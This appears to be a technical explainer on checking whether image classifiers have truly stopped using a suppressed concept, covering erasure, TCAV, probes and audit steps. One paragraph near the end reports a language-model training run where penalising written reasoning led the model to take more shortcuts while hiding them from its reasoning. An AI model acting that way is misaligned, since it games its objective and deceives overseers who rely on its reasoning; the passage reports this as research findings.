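After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to compute the erasure, as the mathematics guarantees. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Comparing stronger probes with the diagnosis alone can miss this remaining information. The strongest probe on the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 from knowing only the diagnosis, which would suggest that the embeddings reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

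The tube also continued to affect the linear diagnosis after LEACE, but in the opposite direction. On the original embeddings, collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to tell from X-rays with neither condition (0.95) than collapsed lungs without one (0.89). After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube were harder to identify (0.61) than those without (0.81). The task-conditional variant brought the two figures close together again, at 0.89 with a tube and 0.85 without.

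LEACE scores better than the task-conditional variant on an ordinary tube probe (0.804 against 0.857, where lower is better), but only because the variant is designed to keep the tube information that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Within a diagnosis, the two leak about equally, and the variant loses much less accuracy on the task. Another published method, which subtracts the concept's average effect from each embedding, made the tube easier for neural-network probes to detect within a diagnosis than it was in the untouched embeddings, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model.

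The X-ray result comes from a single pair of labels with an unusually strong correlation, and each test set had only 34 pictures with a tube and no collapsed lung. On celebrity portraits, the researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly correlated, and knowing the task label made little difference to how well a probe recovered the concept after LEACE. The choice of probe mattered far more. Averaged over the pairs, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new portraits, depending on the model, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

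## How can a classifier pass a TCAV check and still depend on the concept?

Some suppressed classifiers pass the TCAV check even though the concept still affects their answers. For example, a vision transformer with zero slope along its CAV kept most of its errors on biased images. Nobody has traced how the concept reached the output in that network or in others like it. A few of the possible mechanisms have some support from experiments on suppressed networks, and the rest are known only from worked examples or from classifiers that nobody had tried to suppress.

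### A concept stored as a product

Return to the two independent numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that are each $+1$ or $-1$ and are equal only when a photograph contains a ruler. Their product $a_1a_2$ is $+1$ with a ruler and $-1$ without one. Now let the head output that product:

$$h(a)=a_1a_2$$

The output is the concept itself, and nothing else in the photograph matters.

As before, both groups average $(0,0)$ and logistic regression does no better than a constant guess. The pattern-CAV is therefore zero, and LEACE would leave this representation unchanged.

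In practice, the tester would still get a CAV because of sampling error. Suppose the concept dataset has 100 photographs with rulers, 53 of them at $(1,1)$, and 100 without, 49 of them at $(1,-1)$. The difference between the group averages is $(0.08, 0.04)$, which points along $(2,1)$. The gradient of the product is $(a_2,a_1)$, so the slope in that direction is $2a_2+a_1$.

| Representation | Ruler present? | Output | Slope along (2, 1) |
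|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 1 | −3 |
| (1, −1) | no | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | −1 | 1 |

Half the slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 when computed separately for the photographs with rulers and for those without.

Using another CAV would hardly help. Reversing the signs of both numbers reverses the slope but leaves the concept unchanged, so positive and negative slopes come in matching pairs. Any CAV whose two entries differ in size therefore gives a score of 0.5, and the scores would average 0.5 over 500 runs, with very little variation. This looks better than the result for a linear head that actually ignores rulers, whose score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run.

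With the CAV scaled to length 1, the slopes average zero but their average size is 0.89, which shows that the head still depends on the concept. The squared penalty in RR-ClArC would average 1, so training with it would change this head.

A network can easily compute such a head, since two ordinary hidden units are enough to compute $|a_1+a_2|-1$, which gives the same outputs on these four points. A linear head can't do this, so a classifier can depend on the concept in this way only if at least one nonlinear layer follows the tested one. Nonlinear probes have recovered gender from word vectors after linear erasure, which shows that erased representations can hold a concept in nonlinear form. No experiment has yet shown a suppressed classifier whose head uses such a form while its TCAV score stays at 0.5.

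### Testing a single layer

Suppose the next layer computes the product as a single number, $c=a_1a_2$, which the rest of the network outputs unchanged. In that layer the CAV points along $c$, every slope is 1 and the TCAV score is 1.0, so the same classifier passes the TCAV check at one layer and fails it at the next.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a less extreme version of this in an ordinary classifier. They changed the textures in pictures of clothing so that every T-shirt in the training set had spirals and all other shirts had zigzags. They then gradually blended the textures in test pictures and recorded how much the network's predictions changed. Their CAV-based measure predicted these changes best in two of the layers they examined and detected nothing in the others.

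To find out why, they compared each picture's representation before and after the texture changed. A CAV can stand for a concept only if the concept moves every representation in roughly the same direction. By their measure, the best single direction reproduced 24% to 44% of the change, depending on the layer. In a second network, trained on images of lymph-node tissue with altered contrast, it reproduced 37% to 84%. The product example is an extreme case because, if adding a ruler always flips $a_2$, it raises $a_2$ for half the photographs and lowers it by the same amount for the other half.

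The score can also vary between layers for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Pfau and colleagues found that scores were further from neutral in layers closer to the output. They attribute this to the head becoming more nearly linear, which pushes the score towards 0 or 1. They recommend testing several layers. In a network trained on everyday photographs, six of the seven concepts they tried had an influence in the same direction in every layer tested.

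In a residual network, skip connections carry part of the signal past a group of layers, so a CAV taken from inside that group covers only some of what reaches the output. A tester has to take the CAV at a point where all the paths have merged.

It is unknown whether any classifier has passed a TCAV check at one layer while still depending on the suppressed concept. Dreyer and colleagues computed TCAV only at the last convolutional layer of each network, so their results can't show whether the score would have differed at another layer.

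### Flat slopes and full-sized changes

A slope describes what happens under a very small step. A ruler is not a small step, and a head can be flat around every photograph yet rise steeply in the gap between those with rulers and those without. In the skin classifier with melanoma evidence $m$ and ruler indicator $p$, consider the head

$$h=m+10\max(0,\,p-0.4)-10\max(0,\,p-0.6)$$

The score is $m$ at $p=0$ and $m+2$ at $p=1$. It increases only between $p=0.4$ and $p=0.6$, where there are no photographs. The slope along the ruler direction is exactly zero at both $p=0$ and $p=1$.

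Reporting the size of the slopes does not help here, because the measured slopes are zero. Training with RR-ClArC does not help either, because its penalty is zero on every training photograph. In principle, the penalty could even encourage this shape, since a network can satisfy it by moving the steep part of the curve to where there are no examples. The gradient penalty in Concept Distillation has the same limitation.

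Pfau and colleagues proposed a test that takes a finite step. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), moves the representation a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV and records the change in the predicted probability $P_k$ of class $k$:

$$s_k(x)=P_k\big(a(x)+\alpha v\big)-P_k\big(a(x)\big)$$

For the head above, a step of 1 from a photograph without a ruler raises the raw score by 2, which also raises the probability of melanoma. A step of 0.1 changes nothing, and neither does a forward step of any size from a photograph that already has a ruler. The test works only if the step is about as large as the change the concept causes, and if the tester steps forward from inputs without the concept or backward from inputs with it.

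To test RCAV against a known answer, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the lymph-node images and trained a network on them. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how far each prediction moved. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the gradient used in TCAV (chance is 50%). On the textured clothing, RCAV was correct 64% of the time and the gradient 53%.

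They conclude that the gradient fails even for small changes, but their other results make this less certain. The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers. In the other three, the gradient was right 68% to 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 91% for RCAV. When they compared step sizes, RCAV was still right 81% of the time with a step of 0.1, a hundredth of the usual length. Between steps of 0.1 and 10, the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, which suggests that the network's response was close to linear over that range. Some of RCAV's advantage may therefore come from another difference between the two measures, such as its use of probabilities.

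The experiment also didn't test full-sized changes. A step of 10 changed the probability by 0.002 on average, and the paper's advice is to choose a step that changes it by between 0.001 and 0.1. That rule bases the step on how much the probability changes, whereas a suppression test needs a step matched to the concept. But a longer step can move the representation somewhere no real image reaches, where the head's output may mean little.

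Like TCAV's, RCAV's summary score for a class counts signs, so a tester has to look at the individual changes to judge their size. This evidence comes from ordinary classifiers, and nobody has shown that suppression training produces a head that is flat at the examples and steep between them.

### Testing along the direction that training penalised

If a tester measures TCAV along the same CAV that RR-ClArC penalised, a mistake in that CAV affects the training and the test alike.

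Suppose the representation is $(m,p,q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are both 1 with a ruler and both 0 without. The true ruler direction gives $p$ and $q$ equal weight. The head is $m+w_pp+w_qq$, so a ruler adds $w_p+w_q$ to the score. As before, let the classification loss be lowest when a ruler adds 2. For a CAV $v=(0,v_p,v_q)$, training minimises

$$(w_p+w_q-2)^2+\lambda\,(v_pw_p+v_qw_q)^2$$

When the classifier represented the ruler with one dedicated number, a larger $\lambda$ shrank the ruler's influence towards zero. With two numbers, both terms can be zero at once for any $\lambda$, unless the CAV points exactly along the true direction.

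| Angle between the CAV and the true direction | A head with zero slope along the CAV | Effect of adding a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | $m$ | 0 |
| 8° | $m-6p+8q$ | +2 |
| 26° | $m-1.1p+3.1q$ | +2 |
| 45° | $m+2q$ | +2 |

At 45° the CAV points along $p$ alone, and training moves the weight from $p$ to $q$. At 8° the network needs large weights of opposite sign. These amplify any noise in $p$ and $q$, and ordinary penalties on weight size discourage them. An angle of 26° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 90%, which pattern-CAVs exceeded on VGG-16 and filter-CAVs did not reach. A well-aligned CAV therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for the network to pass the check while still depending on the concept.

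A tester who measured the 8° head along a CAV tilted 8° the other way would find a slope of 2.8, which is larger than the slope of the original head $m+p+q$ in any direction within the plane of $p$ and $q$. This classifier can therefore look perfect or worse than before, depending on the test direction.

This mechanism has the most support in classifiers that have undergone suppression. During Concept Distillation on coloured digits, recomputing the CAV more than doubled the measured penalty. The same mechanism could explain the vision transformer's behaviour, but this is inferred only from its accuracy.

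Nothing here requires bad intent, but a developer can also mislead concept-based explanations deliberately.

### A correlated concept takes over

A classifier can stop using rulers and start using something that often appears with them, such as the lighting in a clinic that uses them. Adding a ruler to a photograph would leave the diagnosis unchanged, and a TCAV check for rulers could correctly show no influence. But the classifier would still overdiagnose melanoma at that clinic, and its diagnoses would still be statistically linked to the presence of rulers. This matters more for fairness, because a classifier that ignores faces may still treat men and women differently based on clothing or setting.

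Networks readily substitute one concept for another. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks to name the shapes in computer-generated scenes and controlled how often a torus appeared with an icosphere, a ball built from flat triangles. When the two always appeared together in training, the network recognised tori in new, uncorrelated scenes with 99.5% accuracy but icospheres with only 43.1%. It had learned the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict both. With plenty of training data, accuracy on icospheres began to fall only when the correlation reached about 0.9. With less data, it began to fall at lower correlations.

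An ordinary test set did not reveal the problem because it contained the same correlation as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues detected the failure by removing the icosphere from a scene and checking whether the prediction changed, or by comparing accuracy on scenes with both shapes or neither against accuracy on scenes with just one. After they edited the bill out of real bird photographs, a network still predicted features of the bill with high confidence.

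These networks were trained to detect concepts, and no one had suppressed anything in them. They show that a network that appears to detect one concept may actually be detecting another that appears alongside it. A developer who suppresses the direction labelled "icosphere" in such a network may be suppressing its detection of tori instead.

### Gender in a concept bottleneck

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tried to suppress gender by deleting the concepts that reveal it. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts, then classifies it from those scores alone, here with a single linear layer. Deleting a concept removes its score, so the linear layer has no weight for it.

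The model recognised 200 actions, such as frying and pedalling, in 20,792 photographs of people. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP scored how well each one matched a photograph. The bias measure compared how well the predicted actions revealed a person's gender with how well the true action labels did, after those labels were randomly corrupted until they were no more accurate than the model. The difference, called bias amplification, was 8.19 percentage points.

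To find the concepts to delete, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict gender and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". They also used a language model to rate all the concepts for gender bias, and this identified 46 of them.

| Treatment | Bias amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.19 points | 41.5% |
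| Biased concepts deleted, model retrained | no improvement | not given |
| 50 concepts from the gender model set to zero, no retraining | down by 0.5 points | down by about 0.6 points |
| 46 concepts from the language model's ratings set to zero, no retraining | down by 0.3 points | down by about 0.6 points |
| Adversarial training | 6.87 points | 40.1% |

Tong and colleagues were surprised that retraining didn't improve the results. They suspect that the new weights leaked gender in a different way, through the remaining concepts.

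Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a concept score averages 0.1 standard deviations above the midpoint for men and 0.1 below it for women. By itself, the score identifies gender with 54% accuracy, and nobody would list the concept as biased. The average of 400 such scores would identify gender with 98% accuracy if their noise were independent. Real scores are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but this model had well over a thousand concepts to draw on. In one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the answer. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. Without those 307, the model answered "cooking" instead.

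The experiment shows that gender bias survived the removal of the concepts that most obviously carried it, but it is weaker evidence that retraining moved gender to new weights. Even without retraining, deletion removed at most 0.5 of the 8.19 points, so retraining had little improvement to undo, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. The deleted concepts may have carried only a small part of the gender information. Adversarial training, which acted on the model's answers rather than on a list of concepts, reduced the bias by 1.3 points.

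Tong and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores, but the result for any deleted concept is predictable, because a linear layer with no weight on "a necktie" has zero slope in that direction. The retrained model would look insensitive to every deleted concept, even though its answers revealed as much about gender as before.

### A parallel in language models

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related effect in a small training run, separate from Google's released models, that applied a penalty to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms that openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable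 run without the penalty, such terms stayed about as common as before. The comparison to a classifier is limited because a classifier doesn't write out its reasoning, so it can't learn to omit the concept there. However, the numbers in its representation that carry the concept can change, and the training objective permits that change whenever the penalty covers only some of the numbers.

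## Which checks together can show that suppression worked?

Each of the three goals of suppression needs its own checks.

| Check | Goal | Claim that a bad result counts against | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the concept to inputs, or remove it | Output invariance | The answers ignore the concept | Versions of the concept that nobody tried |
| Accuracy on minority groups, compared with a clean classifier | Output invariance | The classifier does as well as one that never used the concept | Effects that are small or cancel out |
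| Size of the slopes along refitted CAVs | Head insensitivity | The head is flat along those directions | Other directions and larger steps |
| Fresh linear probe | Linear guardedness | No linear predictor beats guessing | Nonlinear traces |
| Fresh nonlinear probes | Erasure | No predictor can recover the concept | Probes that nobody trained |

A failed check is more conclusive than a passed one. If adding a ruler to an image changes one diagnosis, the classifier is not invariant to rulers, but a thousand unchanged diagnoses don't prove that it is.

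### The audit, in order

1. Before suppression starts, set aside a concept dataset that training will never use. It should contain several versions of the concept, because two of the six scale bars in Winkler and colleagues' experiment had no significant effect. The concept should also be equally common in every class, so that a probe can't do well just by predicting the diagnosis.
2. After training, use these examples to fit new CAVs and train new linear and nonlinear probes. The training process has already adapted to the old CAV or adversary.
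3. Repeat the measurements at several layers, including one with nonlinear layers after it. In a residual network, choose points where all the paths have merged.
4. Report the average size of the slopes beside the TCAV score, scaled by the distance between examples with and without the concept. Take a full-sized step along the CAV as well, in case the head is flat only near the examples.
5. Make the same measurements on an unsuppressed copy of the classifier, and along random directions.
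6. Add the concept to real inputs and remove it from others. Compare accuracy on the minority groups with that of a clean classifier.
7. Freeze the feature extractor, retrain the head on the original biased data, and see whether reliance on the concept returns.

Step 5 includes random directions because a test can give a good score to a meaningless concept. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) checked measures of how well a set of concepts accounts for a network's answers. One published measure rebuilt the network's top answer 97.6% of the time from random concepts, but 9.0% of the time from an explanation that was correct by construction.

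They also criticise tests that delete a concept inside the network, usually by setting it to zero. Part of the concept may survive, other concepts may change with it, and the edited activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. These problems are a reason to change real inputs instead wherever possible.

### Checking the edits

Edited inputs need their own checks. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used an image generator to replace the backgrounds of photographs and a second model to approve the results. Only 14% to 43% of the approved edits changed the type of background. A classifier could pass a test built on such edits because most of them left the type of background unchanged, so a person should inspect a random sample of the edits.

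A control edit is also necessary because any large change to a picture can change the score. The control for a ruler could be a blank strip of the same size in the same place. When Alavi used minor pixel changes as the control, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 irrelevant edits. It flagged none when the control was the same kind of edit as the one under test.

The tester should record changes in the score as well as changed answers. In another of Alavi's experiments, pictures of cats and dogs contained eight artificial cues that usually matched the label. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, while a test based on the score found all eight cues.

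### What retraining the head can reveal

Retraining the head on the original data shows whether someone else could make the classifier use the concept again, while retraining it on balanced or edited data shows whether the useful features are still there.

Alavi trained a new last layer for each of two networks. The first was pretrained and recognised birds partly by their backgrounds and a watermark. The new last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. Its representation therefore already contained enough information about the birds, and the fault was mostly in the original last layer. The second network had been trained from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs, using data with four artificial cues. Its worst-group accuracy reached only 19.0% with a new last layer, compared with 71.3% after full retraining, so its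 representation lacked the features it needed.

### Separating a concept from its correlates

A fresh probe can raise a false alarm by detecting something correlated with the concept. Balancing the concept dataset by diagnosis removes one such correlation, but a medical dataset may have dozens. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) proposes measuring all the labelled concepts together, to find how much of the variation in a representation each one explains after accounting for the other concepts and the task label.

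It first uses partial least squares, a statistical method that looks for matching patterns in two tables. Let $A$ hold the activations for each input and $C$ the concept labels and the task label, all standardised. The method finds the weights $u$ and $w$, each of length 1, that maximise

$$\operatorname{cov}(Au,\ Cw)$$

It then subtracts this pattern from both tables and finds the next one, stopping when a new pattern adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

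The second step divides the variation in each pattern among the concepts, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. It assigns that concept all the variation it can explain, and each later concept only the additional variation it explains. The shares for all concepts and the task label, plus an unexplained remainder, sum to 1 at every layer.

Suppose a network's output depends only on sex, and income has a 0.6 correlation with sex. Income alone explains 36% of the variation in the output, so a test of income alone would flag income. ICON accounts for sex first, and because sex explains all of the variation, it attributes none to income.

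Rane and colleagues tested this on 90 networks trained on simulated images, using 100 candidate concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers tested, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

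Rane and colleagues also trained ten skin-lesion classifiers with a black circle on between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. Across these classifiers, ICON's share for the circle at the output, relative to the other concepts and classes, rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited the classifier trained without circles, using test pictures in which circles were increasingly tied to melanoma. ICON's share for the circle was less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's share rose to as much as 12%. The early layers of both clean and biased networks encoded the circle, but only the biased networks carried it through to the output. They therefore advise following a concept across several layers.

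In a network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. That network was 60.0% accurate. A new one trained on data with no link between sex and drinking was only 53.3% accurate (chance is 50%), which supports ICON's result.

None of these networks had undergone suppression. ICON assigns shared variation to the dominant variable, so if rulers are correlated with melanoma and a suppressed classifier still uses them a little, ICON may credit much of their influence to the diagnosis. It also assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, so a concept stored as a product would fall into the unexplained remainder.

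### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

A classifier that no longer uses rulers may still rely on ink. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids known shortcuts and can't show that it uses meaningful features instead.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured the problem with composite pictures of city cars and country cars. In training, both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, matched the type of car 95% of the time. Four correction methods that had labels for only one of these cues reduced reliance on it, but the accuracy gap for the other cue grew to between 1.21 and 3.90 times its original size. The largest increase came from resampling the training pictures to balance the second object:

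| Test pictures | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy after balancing the second object |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object is misleading | 86.6% | 95.6% |
| Only the background is misleading | 82.2% | 32.9% |
| Both are misleading | 28.8% | 30.7% |

A developer who checked only the object would think the suppression had worked. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, so it would not reveal the problem either. The tester has to report each group's accuracy separately to reveal it.

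Alavi uses a simple linear model to explain how this can happen even if reliance on the second cue stays the same. Suppose a lesion classifier adds up three pieces of evidence, each positive when it favours the right diagnosis. The lesion contributes 2, ink contributes 3 or −3, and a ruler contributes 2 or −2. The answer is right if the total is above zero.

| Picture | Total before suppression | Total without the ruler's influence |
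|---|---|---|
| Misleading ink, helpful ruler | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Misleading ink, misleading ruler | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The ruler had been cancelling some of the errors caused by ink. Without it, the classifier gets pictures of the first kind wrong, although the weight on ink hasn't changed. Alavi proves that in this model suppressing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but can lower accuracy on other groups. The same pattern appeared with photographs of birds, where suppressing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%.

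To find out whether the classifier has replaced the ruler with ink or used ink all along, a tester can add ink to the same pictures and measure how much the score changes, both before and after suppression. If the ink's effect has grown relative to the lesion's, the classifier has come to rely on ink more.

### Searching for shortcuts without labels

The ink test works only if someone already suspects that the classifier relies on ink. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use a trained classifier's mistakes to search for unknown shortcuts. They need the correct class of each test picture, but no concept labels.

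For each class, they cut patches from the pictures that the classifier assigned to it and break the patches' activations down into a small number of recurring parts, such as feathers or waves. They then take each misclassified picture and move its representation in the direction that would correct the answer. If a waterbird photographed among bamboo was mistaken for a landbird, the correction might switch off a "vegetation" part. The score for a part is

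$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false}})$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ measures how consistently the correction switches the part on in pictures of the class that the classifier missed. $E_{\text{false}}$ measures how consistently it switches the part off in pictures wrongly assigned to the class. Genuine features should score lower, because a picture of a missed waterbird usually still shows the bird. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut.

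On the bird pictures, the high-scoring parts were mostly vegetation and sea. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random parts gave 43.7%. For blond hair in celebrity portraits, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The random control averaged 45.4% but varied by 17.9 points, so this result is weaker evidence.

The method needs enough mistakes to reveal a shortcut. If the test pictures contain the same correlation as the training pictures, the shortcut causes few mistakes and may go unnoticed. Cutting pictures into patches also makes it hard to find a concept spread over the whole image. In the portraits, the method found hair length and shape, which are only partly linked to gender.

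Alavi's search also starts from mistakes, but uses a vision-language model to describe how they differ from the classifier's most confident correct answers. It then tests each suggestion on edited pictures. In one run on the bird photographs, the search found the watermark only after the background had been corrected for, so a developer should repeat the search after each correction.

### An invented audit

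The lesion classifier in this example and all its results are invented. A developer has trained it to ignore rulers, and an auditor tests it on data not used in training. The minority groups are melanomas without a ruler and benign moles with one.

| Measurement | Suppressed classifier | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score for rulers, refitted CAVs | 0.51 | 0.5 is neutral |
| Fresh nonlinear probe for rulers | 85% | 50% for guessing |
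| Accuracy on the minority groups | 60% | 75% for a clean classifier |
| Accuracy on the majority groups | 88% | 78% for a clean classifier |

Erasure has failed. The concept dataset has equal numbers of rulers in each class, so the probe can't reach 85% by predicting the diagnosis. The probe may be detecting something that accompanies rulers, such as a clinic's lighting. The auditor can rule this out by digitally adding rulers to half of a set of otherwise similar pictures.

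A TCAV score of 0.51 doesn't settle whether the head is insensitive, because the slopes could be tiny, or large with opposite signs. The auditor therefore multiplies the slopes by the activation change that a real ruler causes along the CAV, to estimate how much a ruler moves the classifier's score. If a ruler typically moves the score by 0.9, and the score is usually about 1.2 from the decision threshold, the head is clearly sensitive. If a ruler moves it by only 0.02, no more than random directions do, the head is insensitive along that CAV, and any remaining influence must reach the output some other way.

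Output invariance has probably failed. The spuriousness score, which compares minority-group accuracy with that of the clean classifier, is

$$\left|1-\frac{0.60}{0.75}\right|=0.20$$

This classifier does 10 points better than the clean one on images where rulers match the usual pattern and 15 points worse where they don't. This suggests that it relies on rulers, not that it is generally damaged, but reliance on the lighting could produce the same gap. So the auditor adds a ruler to images of 400 benign moles, and 60 diagnoses change to melanoma. Adding a blank strip instead changes only 6, which shows that the classifier still uses rulers.

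Finally, the auditor retrains the head twice. On balanced data, minority-group accuracy rises to 73%, so the lesion features have survived and a new head would fix most of the problem. On the original data, it falls to 52%, so the feature extractor is not safe to hand to another team with similar pictures.

### Testing predictions or representations

In this audit, the predictions settled whether the classifier used rulers, and the neutral TCAV score added almost no evidence. Kumar and colleagues suggest focusing on predictions more generally. They argue that requiring fair predictions is better defined and easier to interpret than removing a concept from a representation, and matters more if the goal is fair decisions. Their results support this, since they found representations that a probe cannot tell apart even though only one of them uses the concept.

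The main objection is that, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to make the right change to the input for many sensitive concepts. For example, no simple edit turns a tweet into the one its author would have written as a member of another group.

But a tester can examine predictions without editing anything. Rane and colleagues did this for a network that estimates age from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. A linear probe had given high rankings to several concepts, including employment status and sex. For each concept, the researchers tried to assemble one group of people in which it was unrelated to age and a matched group in which the usual link remained. They could do this for six of eight concepts, and the network's average error differed by no more than 0.07 years between the groups.

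The second check was more sensitive. It used age and the other seven concepts to predict both the network's output and the concept in question, then tested whether the prediction errors were correlated. It found a dependence only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, and not for those that only the probe had ranked highly. Neither check proves causation, because an unlabelled feature that accompanies the concept could produce the same pattern.

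These methods need concept labels and enough people in every combination. Rane and colleagues could not assemble the groups for employment status because some categories were missing from some age bands. For example, the youngest band had no retired people. Rare combinations also make minority-group accuracy imprecise. With 34 pictures, as in the chest-tube dataset, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 8 points.

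Internal tests are most useful in such cases, because a tester can fit a CAV or probe on a separate concept dataset that doesn't need the rare combinations. If the test finds a large slope or a recoverable concept, the developer can use that result to decide where to look and which new pictures to collect. A good internal result can't make up for missing evidence about predictions, and it should never outweigh a failed test on changed inputs.

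A feature extractor that others will build on has no final predictions to test, so newly trained probes and trial heads provide the most direct evidence available.
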